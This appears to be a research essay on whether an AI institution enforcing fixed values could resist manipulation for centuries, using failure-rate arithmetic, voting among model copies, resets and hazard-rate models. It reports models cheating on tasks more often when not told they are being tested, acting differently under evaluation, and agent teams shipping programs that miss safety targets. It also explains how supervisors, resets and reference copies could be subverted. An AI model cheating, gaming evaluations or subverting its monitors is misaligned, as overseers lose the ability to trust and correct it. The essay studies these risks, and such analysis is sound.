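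Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they simulated only attackers that did not adapt. They believe the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That may be optimistic, because curves that agree at 10,000 attempts can differ widely at a hundred billion.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure small failure probabilities with fewer samples. The researchers make an unsafe version of a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, which pushes it towards harmful answers. A few hundred samples from this version contain plenty of such answers. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is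 10,000 times as likely to give a certain answer, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Adding up the weights and dividing by the number of samples gives an estimate of the real model's failure rate. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Direct counting would need ten to twenty times as many samples.

They used this method to study harmful requests reworded without any attempt to trick the model. Another AI wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance was 5 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the riskiest paraphrase, about 300 million times higher. The first estimate was too small to confirm by direct sampling, since the checks used only 10,000 samples per request. But if it is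 roughly right, someone who tested only the original wording would have thought the model was close to the one-in-a-trillion standard.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which founders would have. It also depends on an automated judge. Angell and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models that answered single messages without reasoning first. The table shows how far each kind of evidence is from the 300-year requirement.

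| Evidence | How far it reaches | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 129 browser scenarios | *p* below about 2.3 × 10⁻² | 10 orders of magnitude |
| A million clean trials | *p* below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
| Estimates by Angell and colleagues | Rates near 10⁻⁴, checked by direct sampling | 8 orders of magnitude |
| Forecasts by Jones and colleagues | The riskiest of 90,000 queries | 6 orders of magnitude short of 110 billion attempts |

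A larger test would narrow this gap. If developers tested 110 million queries and extrapolated by three orders of magnitude, the most that Jones and colleagues did, they would reach 110 billion. They would still have to assume that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and that future manipulators will send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

### When the AI recognises the test

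Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test that supports it. One reason to doubt a test is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger objects that Anthropic's report gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

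Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also found that the earlier Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words, so someone reading only its reasoning would miss some cases.

A small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

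At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its performance substantially, and giving it a false purpose made its performance substantially worse. A test can therefore understate an AI's robustness as well as overstate it, and founders would need to know which error they were making.

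The AI probably recognises some tests more easily than others. A request to release a stolen warhead looks more like a staged test than a dispute over a fertiliser permit does, so testers may learn least about the cases where a failure would do the most harm. If the AI instead behaved unusually in a random 43% of trials, the other 57% would still count, and the limit on *p* would rise only from 3/*n* to 5.3/*n*.

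### Attackers who do not exist yet

Even if an AI behaved identically in tests and in real use, its testers would still have to decide whom to test it against. Littlewood and Strigini point out that tests can predict a program's reliability only if the test inputs are statistically representative of those it will meet in use, and that results from one environment don't carry over to another. Aircraft engineers can sample the weather, and turbulence doesn't adapt to an autopilot's weaknesses. Manipulators can adapt, and nobody can recruit a representative sample of the people and AIs who will be trying to manipulate an institution in 250 years.

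The founders could spend their $144 billion and record three trillion clean trials against every kind of manipulator they can find, and fifty years later somebody could invent a technique that works one time in a thousand. If one attempt in a million soon used it, the average *p* would be at least one in a billion. At a million attempts a day, the first breach would then come within about 2.7 years on average.

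## How copies, checks and resets change the odds

A breach need not become a lasting compromise, and the institution can lower the chance that it does. This is the strongest reply to the argument that small failure rates add up to certain failure.

Forethought's text proposes that the institution reset its copies to a tested state, consult fresh copies, take majority votes, appoint supervisors, test for loyalty and refuse inputs that cause trouble. These measures affect different parts of the calculation, and each has a drawback.

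### Supervisors, tests and refusals

Suppose a copy that reads applications for chemical plants wrongly approves one manipulative application in a million. A supervising copy sees only the verdict and a short summary, and misses one bad verdict in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in a billion gets past both. The supervisor helps because it never reads the manipulator's text. In Forethought's example, an AI researcher may think about a topic for a long time, but copies that have spent much less time on it must approve every new design.

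A supervisor that relies on the first copy's summary can be misled by it. If an applicant has convinced the first copy that a weapons plant is a fertiliser works, the copy will honestly describe a fertiliser works, and the supervisor will approve it. If the supervisor reads the whole application instead, the same trick may work on it too. Supervisors that see less are therefore best at stopping decisions that look terrible even to someone who hasn't read the application. Tools for reading an AI's internal activity might help, because a supervisor could notice that a copy's goals had changed without reading the argument that changed them.

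A fresh copy has no memory of earlier conversations, so nobody can have spent years manipulating it. But it still has to learn the facts of the case. The more the world has changed since the founders stored it, the longer its briefing must be, and the more chances a manipulator has to influence the briefing.

Loyalty tests shorten the time a breached copy stays in service, though they don't make a breach less likely. If an hourly test catches such a copy half the time, the copy lasts about two hours on average, compared with about four days if the test catches it 1% of the time. The testers can also drift, since they may have to study the argument that affected the copy they are testing. Forethought suggests a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have everyone involved reset.

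Some inputs are impossible to test. Testers may be unable to find the two prime factors of a certain huge number, but any computer can check a proposed pair by multiplying. A copy that became disloyal only on seeing those factors would pass every test until somebody found them. The institution could supervise copies whenever such an input appeared, but it would have to recognise the input first.

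Refusing inputs reduces the number of attempts, *N*. A filter that stops 99% of attempts helps as much as making the AI 100 times more robust, provided the attempts it stops are as strong as the rest. If it stops only amateurs who had almost no chance, the odds barely change. A filter also turns away honest people. Suppose 100 million people write to the AI each day, a million of them manipulators, and the filter blocks 99% of the manipulators and 1% of everyone else. It then blocks 990,000 manipulators and 990,000 honest people, some of whom may have important information, such as an astronomer who has seen a comet.

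An institution could go further and halt philosophy and technology, which would leave the AI with much less to learn. But a civilisation that stopped too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. Frequent resets and some of the tests may also be unethical. Forethought notes that they would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AIs might matter morally too.

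### Five copies and a vote

Suppose five copies hear every case and decide by majority. Each gives the wrong verdict in one manipulated case in a thousand, and their failures are independent. The vote goes wrong only if at least three of them fail, which has a probability of

10 × (10⁻³)³ × 0.999² + 5 × (10⁻³)⁴ × 0.999 + (10⁻³)⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁸

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five. Voting makes wrong verdicts 100,000 times rarer. With nine copies, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, which would meet the 300-year requirement of one in a trillion even though each copy is quite easy to fool.

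Now suppose that 1% of each copy's failures have a cause that defeats all the copies at once. Such common-cause failures happen with a probability of 1% of 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵, and no vote can correct them. If *c* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of a wrong verdict is roughly

*cp* + (the chance that a majority fails independently)

Adding copies shrinks only the second term.

| Copies voting | Wrong verdicts if all failures are independent | If 1% have a common cause |
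|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 101 | 2 × 10⁻¹²⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |

At a million attempts a day, five independent copies would give one wrong verdict every hundred days. If 1% of failures had a common cause, five copies would give ten wrong verdicts a day, and so would 101 copies. For copies that each fail once in a thousand cases to reach a combined rate of one wrong verdict in a trillion, at most about one failure in a billion could have a common cause.

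Identical copies that read the same input are the worst case. If they have no randomness and start in the same state, they all give the same answer, so *c* is 100% and five votes protect no better than one. If they choose their words partly at random, the result depends on how often the input fools each copy. An input that fools each copy 20% of the time fools a majority of five only 6% of the time, but one that fools each copy 80% of the time fools a majority 94% of the time. Voting therefore filters out occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more likely. Forethought recommends voting as a defence against drift that is "effectively random", and suggests giving the voters slightly different backgrounds, but a manipulator searches for inputs that work reliably.

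The institution could require all five copies to agree before it allows anything dangerous. If failures were independent, the chance of a wrong approval would fall to 10⁻¹⁵, but with the 1% common cause it would still be about 10⁻⁵. If each copy wrongly refused 1% of honest applicants, about 5% of them would fail to get unanimous approval. Anyone who wanted to stop the institution from acting would need to manipulate only one copy. That may be acceptable for a weapons ban, where refusing is usually safe, but less so for an institution that has to make sure elections take place.

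### Programs that different people wrote

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the programs vote on the output. Software engineers hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this assumption. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

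Twenty-three of the programs gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Some students, for example, tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The programmers hadn't copied from each other, and the same failures appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

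Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small program and drew a fairly cautious conclusion, that voting might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted. It did not claim that voting was useless.

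A recent replication supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents that used 23 models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program good enough to enter the million-case test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

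Voting still helped. A single program failed in 387 cases on average, and a group of three that decided by majority failed in 131, about a third as many. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed in about 0.3 cases on average, less than a thousandth as many as a single program.

### Errors that language models share

An institution could use different AI models as voters instead of copies of one model. Several recent studies have measured how much independence this provides, though mostly with ordinary questions rather than attempts at manipulation.

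Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors, φ (phi), was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

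*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges at this correlation never raises the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

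For two checkers with the same failure rate *p*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often both are wrong at once:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If *p* is one in a thousand and ρ is 0.3, both fail about three times in 10,000. Adding the second checker therefore makes undetected failures about three times rarer, instead of the thousand times rarer they would be if the errors were independent.

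Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgments from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families, rather than the same family, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity, the share rose slightly. At such high error rates, each model's accuracy matters more than its family. When failures are very rare, the correlation matters more, but the same drop would still remove only about 28% of joint failures.

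The researchers also found a partial check that does not require knowing the correct answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But a model that consistently gets the pair the wrong way round passes this check, and so would an AI that a manipulator had convinced of a false but coherent picture of the world.

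Pairwise correlations can also be a poor guide to how often a whole group fails at once. Suppose three copies each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently. All three might never fail at once, or they might do so a quarter of the time, depending on how the third copy's failures relate to the combined pattern of the other two. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models it studied failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas the rate predicted from pairwise correlations was about 2.3%. Voting could not have produced a right answer to those 17 problems, because none of the models gave one.

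Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If that held for manipulation, each copy of a better model would fail less often, but a larger share of the failures would have a common cause.

The voting rule still makes a difference. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and those that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so a rule requiring unanimity would have passed a wrong answer at most 1.6% of the time, though many votes would have deadlocked.

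Letting the copies talk before they vote may make matters worse. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, when advisers are wrong equally often, a model is more likely to adopt an adviser's errors if they resemble the errors it tends to make. Copies of the same AI tend to make similar errors, which is a problem for Forethought's suggestion that differently informed copies should discuss what to do.

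*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a safety guarantee for a method that uses agreement among several models to decide whether to answer. The method takes an answer from a randomly chosen model and calculates how likely each model was to give it. The further the lowest of these probabilities fall below the average, the more likely the method is to reject the answer. After *R* rejections, the method gives no answer. If *s* of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of those *s* models, even if a manipulator controls all the others.

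Suppose three of five models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of approving a weapons plant, and a manipulator controls the other two. With *R* = 10, the chance of approval is at most one in a hundred million. But this guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, so the risk accumulates over many prompts. The guarantee also depends on the safe models staying safe on that prompt. Kalai and colleagues say the method may protect less against jailbreaks than against hidden faults in individual models, because some jailbreaks work on many models.

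### Teams that check less

The supervision arithmetic relies on an AI checking as carefully in a team as it does alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that it does not always do so. They gave the same task to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. The task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

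The teams gave up more than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five points and one point for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

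The transcripts showed that agents in teams kept to their own parts of the work, so they were less likely to test the finished program or discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover a problem, they were less likely to fix it. Across the five models, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but they explained the gap in the news task less clearly.

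Giving the agents a group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work. All the models came from Anthropic. Nobody was trying to manipulate the agents, so the study doesn't measure how well a team resists attack.

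Adding supervisors can make oversight less reliable if each pays less attention when the job is shared. Suppose a lone supervisor catches 90% of bad decisions. If nine supervisors share the job and each catches only 20%, together they catch about 87%, even if their misses are independent. Appointing a lead may restore their attention, but manipulators would then know whom to approach.

### A race between spread and repair

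A breached copy can pass the argument that convinced it to other copies, either directly or through a file they read. Suppose each breached copy converts others at an average rate of λ (lambda) per hour, and the institution finds and resets each breached copy at a rate of μ (mu) per hour. The next event is a conversion with probability λ/(λ + μ) and a reset with probability μ/(λ + μ). Each event raises or lowers the number of breached copies by one, just as each bet changes the money of a gambler who bets one coin at a time.

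Suppose also that the institution can't recover once *M* copies are breached at the same time, perhaps because that many could block further resets. If *r* = μ/λ is the speed of repair relative to spread, the chance that a single breach gets that far is

(*r* − 1) / (*r*^*M* − 1)

When the speeds are equal, the chance is 1/*M*. The table uses *M* = 20.

| Speed of repair relative to spread | Chance that one breach becomes a lasting compromise |
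|---|---|
| Half as fast | 1 in 2 |
| Equal | 1 in 20 |
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 in 57 |
| Twice as fast | 1 in a million |
| Ten times as fast | 1 in 10¹⁹ |

The one-in-a-million chance of spreading used in earlier examples is therefore possible, but it depends heavily on how fast compromises are detected. If repair slows from twice the speed of spread to 1.1 times, a lasting compromise becomes about 18,000 times more likely. A 90% chance of lasting 300 years would then require each attempt to have at most a one-in-18-billion chance of causing a breach, instead of one in a million.

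Common-cause failures weaken repair as well as voting, because they give the manipulator a head start. If a hidden instruction on a web page breaches ten copies at once, the chance of the breach reaching 20 is one in 1,025, even when repair is twice as fast as spread. If the instruction breaches 20 at once, repair comes too late.

The institution can also reset copies on a schedule, without waiting to detect a problem. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a computer system that does this. The system tolerates any number of failures over its lifetime, even malicious ones, provided that fewer than a third of its copies fail within one short window. In experiments, the window lasted 1.5 to 10 minutes, and the system lost between 2% and 27% of its performance.

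This would greatly change the arithmetic for a value-enforcing AI. Suppose 30 copies face a total of a million manipulation attempts a day, and the institution resets them all every ten minutes. It suffers a lasting compromise only if ten copies give way within the same ten-minute window. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a breach, each window has about 0.7 breaches on average, and only about one window in 260 million has ten or more. There are about 16 million windows in 300 years, so the institution has a 94% chance of lasting that long. Without resets or any other containment, the permitted chance of a breach per attempt was about one in a trillion.

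The time between resets matters a great deal. If the same institution reset its copies once an hour, ten breaches would occur within a single hour about 1% of the time, so the institution would last about four days on average.

The calculation again assumes that breaches are independent. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, there are a hundred breaches a day. If one breach in a million came from an input that worked on all 30 copies at once, such an input would arrive every 27 years on average. The chance of avoiding one for 300 years would then be about one in 57,000. For a 90% chance of avoiding one that long, at most about one breach in a hundred million could come from such an input. The institution might still recover from one if something outside the copies' control reloaded them ten minutes later.

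### What a reset erases

Resets work best against manipulation that takes time. If an argument needs 40 messages to persuade the AI, and the AI returns to its original state after 20, the argument can never succeed. Resets also make testing easier, because testers need to examine only short conversations. If a hidden instruction works at first reading, a reset limits how long the damage lasts, but the instruction is just as likely to work on the next copy.

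A copy that resets every ten minutes can't hear a trial that lasts a week or learn from its mistakes. Forethought would reset copies often where the task allows, and use supervision and repeated tests where it needs a long memory.

Resets also erase the AI's memory of the manipulator. Someone who has tried 400 versions of a false application looks like a first-time applicant to a fresh copy, but remembers how the AI responded to all 400. Returning to exactly the same state makes the AI easier to study, because what the manipulator learns from one copy applies to the next.

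The institution could keep a record of past manipulation attempts and show it to each fresh copy. *BASE* (Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov, 2001) describes a similar way to repair copies of ordinary software, using information that correct copies have stored. An AI's memory is riskier to restore, because it may contain the argument that caused the breach. If most copies have accepted that argument, restoring a copy from the majority's memory will spread it. Even an accurate record of attempts contains text that manipulators wrote.

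The reference copy is the most valuable target because the institution reloads all the others from it. If a manipulator gets a changed version accepted as the reference, every reset meant to repair a copy will install the changed version instead, eventually compromising the whole institution. Error correction would not prevent this, because the changed version arrived through the approved procedure.

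Founders could forbid any change to the reference copy, but then they could never fix a weakness in it. Anyone who found an input that manipulated the AI could use it again after every reset. An AI that resets every ten minutes and gives way again a minute later spends 90% of its time under the manipulator's influence.

If the founders do allow changes, manipulators will concentrate on whoever approves them. With one update a year, each update can have at most a one-in-2,850 chance of installing compromised values if the institution is to have a 90% chance of avoiding them for 300 years. That limit is much easier to meet than one in a trillion, and the institution could spend the whole year checking each update. It could also keep older versions in case an update turned out to be bad. But someone would need the authority to restore them, and a manipulator could try to persuade that person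 or AI that the sound version was the compromised one.

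## Whether the failure rate falls or rises over the centuries

Founders who allow updates to the AI hope that each version will be harder to manipulate than the one before. If they are right, the hazard rate, or yearly chance of failure, falls over time, and a forecast that assumes a constant rate overstates the risk. If manipulators improve faster than the AI does, the hazard rate rises and the same forecast understates the risk.

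When the hazard rate changes, the survival probability depends on its running total:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*H*(*t*))

Here *H*(*t*) is the area under the hazard rate curve from the founding to year *t*, which is roughly the sum of the yearly rates. If *H* levels off at a finite value, *S* levels off above zero and the institution has a chance of lasting forever, but if *H* grows without limit, *S* falls to zero. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the same formula to the risk that technology destroys civilisation, and conclude that a catastrophe is avoidable only if the world eventually keeps getting safer.

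### Three institutions that start at 1% a year

Suppose three institutions each begin with a hazard rate of 1% a year, where failure means a lasting compromise.

The first institution never improves, so its failure rate stays at 1% a year. After 300 years its cumulative hazard *H* is 3, so its chance of survival is e⁻³, or about 5%. It lasts 100 years on average, and its half-life is 69 years.

In the second case, the hazard rate starts at 0.01 a year and halves every 20 years. The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.01 × 20 / ln 2, or about 0.289, which gives a 75% chance of never failing. More than half of the failures happen in the first 20 years. By year 300, the hazard rate is about one in three million a year.

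The third also improves, but its hazard rate is 1/(100 + *t*), which takes a century to fall to 0.5% and three centuries to reach 0.25%. The total is ln[(100 + *t*)/100], which grows more and more slowly but without limit. The chance of lasting *t* years is therefore 100/(100 + *t*), so failure is eventually certain but can take a very long time.

| Yearly hazard rate | Half-life from founding | Average duration | Chance of 300 years | Chance of a million years |
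|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 69 years | 100 years | 5% | Practically none |
| 1%, halving every 20 years | None, since most never fail | Infinite | 75% | 75% |
| 1%, then falling as 1/*t* | 100 years | Infinite | 25% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1%, then falling as 1/*t* | 102,300 years | Infinite | 87% | 40% |

The averages in the last two rows are infinite even though those institutions are certain to fail. A few extremely long-lived cases pull the average up without limit, so the half-life is a better guide. Ord (2023) describes the same survival curve in *The Lindy Effect* and notes that its mean is infinite.

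At every age, the failure rate in the last row is a tenth of that in the third. The institution in the last row is also certain to fail eventually, but it has a 36% chance of lasting three million years, which is long enough to count as lock-in under the definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In*. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might come about, uses the term for stability that lasts only centuries or millennia. By that standard, even the first institution has a small chance of achieving lock-in.

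A falling hazard rate also lets founders start with a less reliable AI. If the rate halves every 20 years, it can start at 0.37% a year and still leave a 90% chance that the values last forever. That starting rate is about ten times the constant rate that gives a 90% chance of lasting 300 years. At a million attempts a day, the AI could start with a one-in-100-billion chance of a lasting compromise per attempt, but by year 300 that chance would have to be about one in three quadrillion and keep falling after that.

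### A long record without any improvement

When an institution has lasted 200 years, its guardians may have learned only that it was robust all along, as in the Beta model, and not that it has become more robust. Their estimate of its robustness can rise even while the institution gets worse. Ord considers a hazard rate of unknown scale that rises as a power of time, for example by doubling whenever the institution's age doubles. If every scale up to some maximum is equally likely, each further year of survival still raises the expected remaining lifetime. This is not true if the hazard rate grows exponentially.

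The second institution's hazard rate could also fall without any repairs. Suppose founders build many institutions, each with a random number of fatal flaws, averaging 0.289, that nobody can fix. Manipulators have an even chance of finding any given flaw within 20 years. Across all these institutions, the hazard rate starts at 1% and halves every 20 years because the flawed ones fail first. The 75% that had no flaws last forever. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) uses this construction to explain that mortality falls after birth because individuals who carry more hidden risks die earlier, even if nobody's own risk declines.

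Researchers have measured how hazard rates change for AI agents, but only within tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Ord gave up that view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a curve that lets the hazard rate vary with time. For most agents, the rate fell roughly as *t*^(−0.4). On a task ten times as long as those it completes half the time, such an agent succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the rate were constant.

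On that curve *H* still grows without limit, so failure remains certain on a long enough task. The decline in the failure rate may also come partly from averaging over easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in his earlier paper, and it was measured in agents that nobody was trying to manipulate.

### Buying stability in stages

The founders could extend the institution's life in stages instead of securing a million years on the first day. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

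Whether the leaders can last forever depends on the risk at each stage. If every stage has a 5% chance of failure, they have a 77% chance of completing the first five stages, which take 310 years, and a 42% chance of completing 17 stages, which take 1.3 million years. Because each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, the hazard rate falls roughly as 1/*t*, but this is too slow to prevent certain failure eventually. To have a chance of lasting forever, the leaders must also reduce the risk per stage. If it starts at 5% and halves with each stage, they have a 90% chance of never failing.

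Forethought's longer text gives reasons a gradual approach would make lock-in easier to begin. The founders can spread the cost over time and start before they have all the necessary technology. They can also put off deciding exactly which values to fix, so people who would never agree to permanent lock-in might agree to a few stable decades.

Gradual improvement requires finding and repairing weaknesses. If the AI starts with a limited number of weaknesses, each repair leaves fewer for manipulators to find. Attack success rates on the same tests have fallen between some recent Claude models, which is consistent with this, but two models released months apart can't establish a trend over centuries.

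### When technology stops changing

New technology has often changed people's values. Forethought's text gives the examples of agriculture, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped to spread Protestantism. Once a civilisation has invented everything important, or has banned further invention, this source of change disappears. Manipulators might also run out of new methods.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to doubt that stopping technological development is safe. If existing technology carries a constant risk, stopping makes that risk permanent, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Likewise, an institution that stopped all research while its AI still had a small weakness would keep that weakness.

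They also consider risks that come from developing something new, which stopping does reduce. Likewise, a ban on inventing arguments might work for a value-enforcing AI if people can manipulate it only with a new kind of argument, but it won't help much if someone can succeed by trying the old ones often enough.

### Reducing the number of attempts

A dominant institution could also lower the hazard rate by preventing manipulation attempts. According to Forethought's text, loyal AIs could far outnumber everyone else and watch them all. The text puts the 2022 cost of renting computing power probably equal to a human brain's at about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall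 would cut the yearly cost to $7 trillion, and an economy run by AGI might be much richer than ours.

The institution might not need to watch anybody. In MacAskill's essay, a post-AGI regime designs most new beings, including their preferences, so that they support it. Hardly anyone would want the values to change, so few would try to manipulate the institution. This may be the most effective way to reduce attempts, but it is also the most disturbing for anyone who dislikes the values.

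If people can talk the AIs out of their loyalty, the institution has to monitor what people say as well as what they build, and manipulators may target the surveillance system too. Suppose the hazard rate would be 1% a year without surveillance, and surveillance stops 99.9% of attempts. If manipulators control the surveillance system 1% of the time and let every attempt through, the average hazard rate is about 0.011% a year. Surveillance then reduces the hazard rate by a factor of about 91 instead of 1,000, and about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the periods when manipulators control the system.

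### Attackers who keep improving

Manipulators will also get better AI over time. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, risk is the product of two quantities, one that rises as technology advances and one that falls as safety policies and tools improve. The total risk is finite only if safety improves fast enough.

The same is true of a contest between repairs and attacks. Suppose repairs alone would halve the initial 1% hazard rate every 20 years, but attackers' strength (their number multiplied by their skill) keeps doubling.

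| Attackers' strength | Resulting hazard rate | Chance of 300 years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Halves every 20 years | 75% | 75% |
| Doubles every 40 years | Halves every 40 years | 56% | 56% |
| Doubles every 25 years | Halves every 100 years | 28% | 24% |
| Doubles every 20 years | Stays at 1% | 5% | None |
| Doubles every 15 years | Doubles every 60 years | 1 in 450 billion | None |

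A modest increase in the attackers' speed turns a good chance of lasting forever into near-certain failure within three centuries. Nobody knows which side would improve faster. The institution has more resources and can ban AI systems better than its own. Forethought's text suggests that it might have to, because a loyal watcher may not understand what a more capable AI is doing. However, the defenders fail if even one attack succeeds.

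The institution can limit how often people address its working copies of the AI, but it can't count the attempts that an attacker makes in private on a stolen copy. The attacker can try a billion inputs on the stolen copy, choose one that works reliably and send it to a working copy. The institution then sees a single attempt, whose chance of success may be close to 100%.

Storing backups at more sites protects the AI better against earthquakes but makes theft more likely. If the institution stores the AI at ten sites and thieves have a one-in-10,000 chance per year of copying it from each, they have a 26% chance of getting a copy within 300 years. After a theft, the institution would have to change the AI enough to make the stolen copy useless for practicing manipulation.

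### Repairs that create new weaknesses

Changing the AI has its own risks. Suppose it starts with 30 weaknesses, and each has a 1% chance of causing a lasting compromise before the institution repairs it. If repairs never cause new problems, the institution has a 74% chance of getting through all 30. If each repair creates half a new weakness on average, it will have to deal with about 60 in total, and its chance falls to 55%. At nine new weaknesses for every ten repairs, the expected total is 300 and the chance is about 10%. (The last two figures assume that the number of new weaknesses per repair follows a Poisson distribution.)

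The economist Robin Hanson thinks such problems are normal in complex systems. Hanson argues in *More Than Death Fear Decay* that firms, software, legal systems and brains become harder to adapt as they accumulate changes, so their chance of death usually rises with age. Hanson thinks people who imagine an eternal mind that preserves its values have not thought enough about this decay.

Resets partly address this objection, since the original AI doesn't age in storage. But any repairs to the original may cause the decay Hanson describes.

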